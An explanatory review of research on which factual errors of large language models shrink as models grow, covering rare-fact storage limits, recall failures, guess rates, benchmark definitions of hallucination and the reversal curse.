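# Which factual errors of language models shrink with scale and which persist

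## Types of factual error, and what it means to scale a model

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods in the same fluent, assured tone, such as a wrong date of birth, a journal article that does not exist, or a detail that is not in the document they are summarizing. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations or confabulations. Larger models generally retain more facts, and some kinds of error become rarer as models grow while others persist, depending on what causes them.

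### How a model learns, and what developers can scale

A language model is trained on an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually follows would have been slightly more probable. Parameters are numbers, with millions of them in small experimental models and hundreds of billions in some large ones. They hold whatever the model learns of grammar, reasoning and fact, and there is no separate list of facts. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant and also affects how readily it responds "I don't know".

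A fact that appears often in the text gets many of these adjustments. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, say that the expected adjustment a fact makes to the parameters is proportional to its frequency. Training therefore reinforces the name of a capital city far more than an obscure engineer's birthplace.

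Clean training text would not solve the problem either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model which fits its training text well will produce some errors even if that text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a sorting device. Mix true sentences with random false ones, half and half, and count a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least about twice the rate at which this sorting goes wrong, minus some correction terms that are usually small. Spelling has patterns, so a model can sort spellings well. Birthdays have none. If someone's birthday is missing from the text, nothing distinguishes the true date from 364 false ones, and a false one makes an equally fluent sentence. (A model that always answered "I don't know"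 would escape the theorem, but it would be a hopeless model of language.)

Developers can scale a model by adding parameters, which gives it more room to store information from its training data, or by adding training data, which may bring in new facts or repeat rare ones. Usually they do both. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion tokens of training text for the smallest and 14 trillion for the largest.

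Developers can also add thinking time, in which a model uses extra computation to generate intermediate text before its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes models that learn, through rewards in post-training, to try different strategies and recognize mistakes in this text. Thinking does not change the parameters, so it cannot store a missing fact, but it may help the model recall a stored fact or infer an answer from other stored information. From here on, "scale" on its own means the number of parameters, not training data or thinking time.

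### Eight causes of false statements

- Rare-fact errors: the training text mentions a fact too seldom for the model to store it. Asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, as Kalai and colleagues report. The right date is in autumn.
- Recall failures: the model has stored the fact, but the question does not bring it out. An example in Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, is a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot say which famous band played its first gig there.
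- Fabricated citations: the model assembles a plausible reference to a work that does not exist. A Llama model credited Kalai with a 2007 dissertation at MIT called "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games"; the title and the year are both wrong.
- Learned misconceptions: the training text repeats a popular falsehood and the model repeats it too, for instance that people use only a tenth of their brains.
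- Extrapolation to questions with no true answer: a user asks about a printer from the brand JetPrintIMIO, and the model describes one. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, use this prompt because no such brand exists.
- Guessing: the model could abstain, meaning say that it does not know, and answers anyway. In an illustration from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), *AA-Omniscience*, a model puts the energy content of a ton of coal coke at 28.0 million Btu. The reference answer is 24.8, and the test's instructions tell models to answer only if confident.
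- Unsupported additions to a source: a model summarizes a press release and supplies a launch date that the release never mentions.
- Accumulation in long answers: a biography puts its subject at the wrong university in the second sentence, and by the fourth it is naming the professors who taught there.

A single false sentence can fall under several of these types. The birthday is a rare fact, but each of the three dates was also a guess, because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. The dissertation example adds a problem specific to citations, where several details must all match one real work. Badhe and colleagues attribute the loss of rare knowledge to a combination of weak training signals, interference between stored facts, post-training, and the rules for picking tokens when the model answers. It is often more useful to ask which change would have prevented an error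 than to look for a single cause.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) built a test on that idea. They asked a model the same question with different wording, instructions and settings for choosing tokens, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the model had access to the fact. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, the fact is probably missing or inaccessible. They use "confabulation" only for this second outcome, which is narrower than the usual sense. The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings, but another rewording might still succeed, so the count of inaccessible facts is an upper bound.

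An answer marked wrong can be correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a grader that demands an exact match will reject a correct answer if the answer key lacks that variant of a name. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a "hallucination". Bang and colleagues would not apply the word to a learned misconception, since the model's answer agrees with its training text. The distinction matters for finding a remedy, but misconceptions stay on the list of factual errors because someone who believes the answer is equally misinformed.

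### Accuracy, guess rate and error share

Suppose a grader sorts every answer in a test as right, partly right, wrong or abstained. Three quantities then describe the model:

- accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions
- guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (partly right + wrong + abstained)
- error share = wrong answers ÷ all questions, which equals (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

The first two follow the formulas of Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis and call the second the "hallucination rate". The name "guess rate" is slightly imprecise, because the rate counts every wrong answer, including misconceptions to which the model assigns high probability.

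In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, each answer is either right or wrong. A small model gets 300 right and guesses wrong on 40% of the other 700. A large model gets 600 right and guesses wrong on 80% of the other 400.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 300 | 280 | 420 | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| Large model | 600 | 320 | 80 | 60% | 80% | 32% |

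The large model has twice the accuracy of the small one but makes 40 more errors. Its extra knowledge reduced the number of questions it could get wrong by a factor of 1.75, from 700 to 400, but its guess rate doubled from 40% to 80%. At a guess rate of 40%, it would have made 160 errors. At 70%, it would have made as many errors as the small model.

Something close to this happened with GPT-5. OpenAI reports that, without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA right and 26% wrong, while the full gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. These figures give guess rates of about 33% and 89%. OpenAI's older o4-mini had nearly the same accuracy as gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24%, but it almost never abstained and got 75% of the questions wrong.

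Error share can also fall with size. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two OpenAI models with downloadable parameters, one with roughly 20 billion and the other with roughly 120 billion. On SimpleQA, the larger model answered 78.2% of questions wrongly and the smaller one 91.4%. On PersonQA, a test about people, the guess rate rose with size from about 63% to 70%, but error share still fell from 53.2% to 49.1% because accuracy nearly doubled. A bigger model that is more accurate but also guesses more may therefore have a higher or lower error share, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

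Readers of this literature have to watch the phrase "hallucination rate", because papers divide the same wrong answers by different totals. Applied to the invented test, the three common definitions give these results:

| "Hallucination rate" means wrong answers as a share of | Used by | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions not answered correctly | Jackson and colleagues | 40% | 80% |
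| all questions | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* | 28% | 32% |
| questions attempted | Bang and colleagues | 48% | 35% |

The large model looks better by the last definition but worse by the other two. Real results show the same split. When Bang and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 models short questions drawn from Wikipedia, the share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 48% at 8 billion parameters to 37% at 70 billion. But the smaller model declined to answer 83% of the questions and the larger one only 52%, so wrong answers as a share of all questions rose from about 8% to 18%.

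Elsewhere in the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI measures errors by claim instead of by question, using "hallucination rate" for the percentage of individual factual claims that contain an error. Definitions of hallucination also vary. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

### What counts as evidence about size

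The cleanest evidence comes from models that researchers train from scratch on text they control. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) uses short biographies of invented people, with names like Lunsawi MVorbel LOrlochefen, and fixes how many times each person appears in training. Each biography gives a birthplace, university, employer and so on. The test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "was born in", and checks whether its top prediction is the right token. These people appear in no other text, so the number of exposures is exact.

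In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) count only errors whose right answer appears word for word in the training set, so missing data can't explain them. Researchers can also control the number of facts. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes models of 35 million parameters that learned 15,000 invented profiles, a number chosen to strain a model of that size. When trained only on biographies, the models recalled 83.8% of the facts. When they also had to learn the same facts as questions and answers, recall from the biographies dropped to 18.8%. Nobody could trace such a drop to competition for space in a commercial model whose training text is unpublished.

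These experiments sacrifice realism. The smallest Gemma 3 model has nearly thirty times as many parameters as those 35-million-parameter networks, and real text is far messier than biographies built from templates. They are good for studying how models store facts, but provide little evidence about when a finished assistant will abstain.

A size ladder is a family of models built in several sizes. The best ladders hold everything else fixed. The *Pythia* (2023) models, made for research, share an architecture and saw their training data in the same order. Commercial ladders are less controlled. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times the parameters of the smallest but also seven times the training text, so differences between them are partly due to data. Calderon and colleagues use the Gemma ladder to argue that scale mainly helps models store facts. They may well be right, but we can't tell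 from the ladder alone how much of the gain comes from parameters.

Comparisons of released models from different developers are the weakest evidence about the effect of size, though they cover the systems people use. These models also differ in data, post-training and date, and for many closed models nobody outside the company knows the number of parameters. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately 16 models from four families produced scholarly references. Model size and the amount written on a topic explained 60% of the variation across all 16 models, and 74–94% within single families. Part of that gap arises because two of the four families had only three models each, and a curve fits so few sizes easily. The rest reflects other differences between developers' models.

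*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of coding requests that no program can satisfy, shows how differences in training can be mistaken for an effect of size. For tasks that computing theory rules out, the rate of made-up solutions was 0.49 among models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and 0.32 among those of 80 billion or more. The two gpt-oss models fall into the same two size ranges but share a training recipe, and their rates were much closer, at 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.26 for the larger. Over the whole test, both had a rate of 0.46. One pair is weak evidence, but it is a better-matched comparison than the pooled groups.

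Post-training and release date can affect the error share more than size does. Llama 3.3 70B came out later than Llama 3.1 70B and has the same number of parameters. In the Wikipedia test of Bang and colleagues, it got more questions right (40% against 30%) but declined far fewer, and its error share was about 40%, against 18% for Llama 3.1 70B. No step in size within the Llama 3.1 family, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, changed the error share that much.

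Thinking time is much easier to isolate, because researchers can often switch thinking on and off in the same trained model. Calderon and colleagues did this with all 13 models they tested, so training data and parameter count cannot explain the differences they found between the two settings.

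## Rare facts: storage capacity and frequency in the training data

A model can't work out the year a particular museum opened, even with extra reasoning, because nothing else it has learned implies that year. If training didn't store the year in the model's parameters, the model has to guess or abstain. Errors about rare facts therefore depend more directly on model size than other errors do, though how often the training text states the fact also matters.

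### How much a parameter can hold

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) applies this to founding years. An institution founded between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible founding years, and nine questions that each halve the range will narrow them down to one, so the year takes about 9 bits. Knowing that most universities are fairly young reduces this slightly. Li calls such facts incompressible because no improvement in reasoning removes the remaining bits.

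In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) used controlled sets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) to measure how much a model can store. They found a limit of 2 bits per parameter, even when they rounded each parameter to 8 bits. A later estimate by Morris and colleagues, cited by Bojie Li (hereafter Li), is about 3.6 bits per parameter. The usual range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter comes from these two estimates.

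At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. If each founding year takes 9 bits, that is enough for at most about 220 million founding years, or 400 million at 3.6 bits per parameter. A real model would hold far fewer, because its parameters also have to store grammar, reasoning skills and the names of the institutions.

*Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. But such ceilings assume ideal training, in which the model sees each fact often enough. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

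### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of size

Some facts appear in print far more often than others. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, a power law in which the thousandth most common item appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Suppose that facts follow it too, and that a model stores the most frequent facts first until it is full. A model with ten times as many parameters would then store ten times as many facts, but each added fact would be rarer than any the smaller model stored.

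Now suppose that there are F facts in all, that the model stores the K most frequent, and that people ask about each fact in proportion to its frequency. The frequencies 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/K add up to roughly ln K, so

accuracy ≈ ln K / ln F

If there are a billion facts in the world, a model that stores a million of them answers about 67% of the questions. Each tenfold increase in the number of stored facts adds 11 percentage points, so a model that stores 10 million answers 78% and one that stores 100 million answers 89%.

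The logarithm arises because people ask about some facts more often than others. If they asked about all billion facts equally often, the same three models would score 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and accuracy would rise in direct proportion to size. Li attributes the logarithm to the number of facts above the frequency cutoff, but this seems to be a mistake, because under Zipf's law that number is K, which grows in proportion to capacity.

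Accuracy on facts of similar rarity stays near zero while models are too small, climbs steeply over some range of sizes, and then levels off. Li describes each band of rarity with an S-curve of this kind. The sum of several S-curves with different midpoints looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

### Counting documents

The classic evidence on frequency comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of trivia questions right when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. By the 2-bit estimate, this model had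 room for at least 25 times the contents of Wikipedia and textbooks, so a lack of space can't be the whole explanation for its errors on rare facts. Another reason is that ten documents give training very few chances to adjust the parameters.

Counting shared mentions is a crude method. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some that was relevant. Still, the pattern held across two question sets and several model families, and it matches what Smith and colleagues later found for scholarly references.

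Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the causal link. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. Then they took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the name in the question and the name in the answer, and trained the model again from scratch on the remaining 70% or so of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many documents but changed little on those that had had few, which the original model could rarely answer anyway. This is good evidence that the model learned these facts from those documents, but it does not show how many documents a model needs.

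Their forecast for larger models has held up less well. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). They extended this line and concluded that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (a quintillion) parameters to match people or a strong specialized system. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion, a thousand times fewer. The required size varies considerably between model families and question sets, according to the appendix, which may explain the difference.

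Neither number is a good guide to what a rare fact costs today. The BLOOM models span a 300-fold range of sizes, and the forecast extends the line by a further factor of more than five million. If accuracy on rare facts follows an S-curve, a line drawn through its lower part greatly overstates the size needed. The human benchmark was also generous, since those people had the text to read. (Given the same text, models did well on rare facts too.)

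Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data would help much either. They counted the relevant documents for each question in five text collections and found that the counts were highly correlated between collections (0.87 to 0.97), so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

### Training on facts that never repeat

Hron and colleagues trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, each in the form of a subject, a relation and an object. Each fact appeared exactly once per pass through the data. In the test, a model received a subject and a relation, such as a person and "date of birth", and had to supply the object. It could not abstain, so every answer was either right or wrong.

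With the data held fixed, larger models made fewer errors, and so did models that went through the data more times. For a given model size and number of passes, going from 1% of the graph (about 6.5 million facts) to 10% (about 65 million) raised the error rate. Adding web text usually has the opposite effect, probably because it repeats old facts as well as adding new ones. Here all the added facts were new, and the model had to fit them into the same parameters.

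To get 5% or fewer of its training facts wrong, a model had to be about ten times the size that a widely used rule recommends for that much training data. The rule, by Hoffmann and colleagues, balances parameters against data for a given computing budget. Training a model with ten times the parameters takes about ten times the computation. The models also needed 20 or more passes through the data, whereas developers of ordinary models typically make one or a few.

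Even on the smallest data set, the largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong. It had enough capacity to store them all, since 2 bits per parameter gave it nearly 500 bits for each fact, far more than a name or a date requires. Some of the errors came from randomness in choosing tokens. When the model always took the most probable token, the error rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the valid answers to questions with several, such as the tracks on an album.

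Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts that were not in the training data. The models presumably got some answers right because certain relations have only a few likely objects. A date of birth has too many possible values to guess this way, which fits a theorem by Kalai and colleagues that ties a base model's errors to the share of facts appearing only once in its training text. Making many passes through the data eventually raised the error rate on unseen facts, so better memorization came with somewhat worse generalization. The errors that remained in larger models were also harder for a trained detector to spot.

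All of these models were small by current standards, and their training data contained no ordinary sentences. Hron and colleagues do not rule out that much larger models could infer more of the unseen facts.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li's test covers far larger and newer models. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from facts that almost every model has stored to facts that almost none has. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its questions landed in the two easiest tiers regardless of the difficulty Li requested, since a model can't reliably write questions about facts it hasn't stored. For the harder tiers, Li sampled obscure institutions, places and works from Wikidata, and computer scientists from publication indexes. For each scientist, the model must name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The correct field alone earns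 half a point.

Six reference models determine the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly.

| Tier | Example | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | Qwen 3, 235 billion |
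| 5 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed |
| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | None |

Li ran 201 models and fitted a line to 93 open ones with known parameter counts, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion:

accuracy ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The fitted line gives an accuracy of about 40% for models with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. It accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between the models (R² = 0.91). Turning on thinking raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average across 30 pairs, and did not raise it at all in tier 7.

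Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that total parameters predict these models' accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters do (0.41). The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, yet it scored 45%, close to the 47% of the version that uses all of its 32 billion. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), a replication of an earlier version posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that part of the gap between the two R² values arises because active parameter counts fall in a narrow range. It also reports that the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger with active parameters. Total size still looks like the better measure of what a model can store, but its advantage looks smaller than the difference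 in R².

Li tested whether rare facts follow the "Densing Law", a proposed regularity by which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If they did, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimated a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning, models of equal size gained about 2 points a month. Accuracy on rare facts also changed little across three generations of Google's Gemma: Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 43%, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion and Gemma 4 with 31 billion both scored 47%.

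Some improvement may have gone undetected, since at the upper end of the interval a year of progress would be worth nearly a doubling in model size. There are also exceptions, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 75% with 284 billion parameters, while the older DeepSeek V3 scored 69% with 671 billion. Training recipes can make a difference. In *Physics of Language Models*, putting the name of the source website at the start of each training document significantly increased how much knowledge a model stored. But the Densing Law's rate is far outside the interval, and such gains haven't added up to a clear trend across developers.

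Well-known subjects can have obscure details, so a model's accuracy on a fact probably depends on how often the training text states that fact. The subject's fame is only a rough guide to this. In Li's data, for subjects with pages in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding years. For the most obscure subjects, with one to five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but very few say when it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because citations are full of journal names and dates. They did worse than predicted on the founding years of towns.

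### How far to trust the test

The fit of 0.91 is partly a product of the method. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Many of them were probably ambiguous, as Li argues, but dropping them also removes evidence that larger models don't always know more. The reference models with known sizes are 4 to 15 times apart in size, and every tier counts equally, which strongly favors a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The more informative result is that models from 19 developers fall near the same line, which the method did not guarantee.

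Five of the six reference models are also among the 93. Kimi K2.5 got 92% in tier 5, which it helped define, while the equally large Kimi K2.6 got 83%. When Li predicted each model from a line fitted to the others, the fit barely changed, but this check doesn't correct for how the questions were selected. Li also left out open models that abstained unusually often or that post-training had impaired. In the set of 100 models used to test the Densing Law, size alone accounted for 81% of the variation.

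Abstentions are another problem, because an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 only 51%. The newer model abstained on 85% of tier 5 questions and the older one on 15%, so most of the drop probably reflects caution rather than lost knowledge. Growing caution seems unlikely to be hiding an improvement in newer open models, because the first version of the test also found no upward trend, even though it favored models that abstained by deducting a point for each wrong answer.

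When Sturb and LawrenceC replicated the paper's work, they found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li, the paper's only author, replied that an AI agent had produced the first version in about four days, with no review. Li conceded that the work had been premature, then dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is so wide that it is of little use for working out the size of a closed model.

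The result on newer models held up much better and is the best-supported finding in the paper. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, without the open reference models, and with both ways of handling negative scores. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

### What a tenfold increase in size buys

Li also fitted a separate line to each tier. The table shows the average gain for a tenfold increase in size, along with results for two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

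| Tier | Average gain per tenfold increase | 8B right | 70B right | 8B wrong | 70B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 points | 97% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 14.4 | 96% | 99% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 27.5 | 51% | 81% | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 29.7 | 26% | 57% | 12% | 9% |
| 5 | 22.4 | 3% | 22% | 3% | 4% |
| 6 | 7.7 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 7 | 2.2 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 10% |

In tier 3, the larger Llama model answered far more questions correctly than the smaller one, and its error share was 4% rather than 12%. In tier 7, its accuracy was only one point higher, and its error share was four points higher. The difference amounts to fewer than a dozen questions, so it is weak evidence, but Bang and colleagues saw the same pattern when these models answered questions drawn from Wikipedia. The larger model abstained less often, although it had learned few more of the rarest facts.

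The averages for tiers 6 and 7 understate what the largest models gain, because they include many models too small to have stored any of these facts. Among Li's open models with roughly 70 to 125 billion parameters, median accuracy was about 7% in tier 6 and 4% in tier 7. Among those with 670 billion or more, the medians were about 23% and 12%. The larger models also tend to be newer and come from different developers, so size may not explain the whole difference.

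Tier 7 scores also partly reflect lucky guesses. SmolLM2, with 362 million parameters, answered 18% of tier 7 questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-5. It almost never abstained, and some of the questions are easy to guess. For example, a model may answer "Canada" to a question about Tadekho Hill even if the hill never appeared in its training data. Even with lucky guesses included, the typical open model of 670 billion parameters or more answered just over one in ten tier 7 questions correctly.

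## Facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model gives the wrong founding year for a town, the answer alone doesn't show whether the year is missing from its parameters or is stored there but wasn't recalled. Adding parameters may fix the first problem, while rephrasing the question or giving the model time to think may be enough to fix the second. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish the two, and they conclude that recall rather than storage is now the main limit on the factual accuracy of the strongest models.

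### Encoding and recall in WikiProfile

WikiProfile covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the article's text up to "along with bassist" and check whether it continues with Paterson's name. Chatbots do not always continue a text as expected, so a second task gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name. The model answers without thinking, and a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either task.

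The model answers the recall questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask, in different words, who the bassist was. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians from Friends Again. The fact counts as known only if the model passes all four. It answers each question eight times and passes a question if more than half of its answers are right, not counting abstentions and partly right answers.

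The table gives results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts except in the last column.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
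| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |

From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures became more common mainly because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly, shown in the last column, was 6% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 47% for the 27-billion-parameter model. This suggests that scale also improves access to stored facts, although Calderon and colleagues infer that it does not necessarily do so. The real improvement is probably greater, since the facts that only the larger model encoded are likely to be harder to recall. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model's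 extra training data, though.

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. With thinking, these shares were 12% and 11%.

Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of articles and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed articles and 85% of those from the most-viewed. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that the difficulty with rare facts has shifted from storage to recall. Recall does cause more failures than encoding for the least-viewed articles. But because both encoding rates are close to 100%, the difference between them could hardly be large, and facts from the least-viewed articles were still eleven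 times as likely to be unencoded (5.5% against 0.5%).

An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, suggests why obscure facts are hard to recall. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of those people, and tested the models on the other half. When each person had a single biography, the models memorized the text but could answer almost no questions about it, regardless of model size or training time. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order.

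Varied text led the models to attach each fact to the person's name. Without that variety, they spread the information across the other words of the biography and didn't recall the fact when a question contained only the name. Text about an obscure person probably varies less than text about a famous one. Unlike its recall questions, WikiProfile's encoding tasks supply the words that originally came before the answer.

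### How the definitions widen the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding tasks, but as known only if it answers all four recall questions correctly. This difference in criteria would produce a gap even if the model had no particular trouble with recall. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would pass at least one encoding task for 99% of facts but answer all four recall questions for only 66%. Real results on the same fact are correlated, so this example overstates the effect.

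In the published figures, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, but met the strict standard of passing all four questions for only about 65%. About half of its apparent recall failures are therefore facts that it could recall in the original direction but not in reverse. A user who only wants the bassist's name would not notice these failures. Even by the more lenient standard, recall is a larger problem than encoding on this test, because GPT-5 failed at least one direct question on 17% of its encoded facts and failed to encode only about 5% of all facts.

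Wording seems to matter less than direction. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests for differences between the two phrasings and found no significant difference. But the tests compared overall success rates, which can match even when a model fails on different facts in each phrasing. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a failure in an older model, Llama 2 7B. The model completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's expertise with "mathematics", but when asked a question about his professional field, it replied that the biographical information provided did not make this clear.

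Jiang and colleagues also decoded the model's internal state at each layer, one of the successive stages of computation that lead to a token. When the model answered correctly, the right answer had ranked first at some intermediate layer about 78% of the time. When it failed on a fact that it could produce with another phrasing, this happened about 31% of the time. So in most failures the model never retrieved the fact, though in some it did and later layers suppressed it.

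A more serious worry is that the passage in the encoding tasks, typically about 100 words long, may let a model infer an answer it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that are hard to guess and by switching thinking off. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer much from the passages. A stronger model could infer more, and switching thinking off doesn't stop it from drawing simple inferences while it computes the next token. Testing a model on facts that first appeared after its training ended would be a good check, because it could get them right only by inference or luck.

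*Inside-Out* (2025) provides evidence of stored but inaccessible facts without relying on such passages. It compares the knowledge in a model's internal states with the knowledge in its answers. In the most extreme case, the internal states identified the right answer perfectly, yet the model was unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer when the question gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. It happens partly because of how models train. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes a model more likely to produce Pfeiffer's name after Cruise's, but gives it no practice at producing Cruise's name after Pfeiffer's.

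In "The Reversal Curse" (Berglund et al., 2023), researchers trained existing models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) supplied the right name for 96.7% of prompts containing the description. When prompted with the name instead, it gave the right description 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences gave the name first, models prompted with the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither paraphrases nor extra examples of other facts in both orders helped. However, models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

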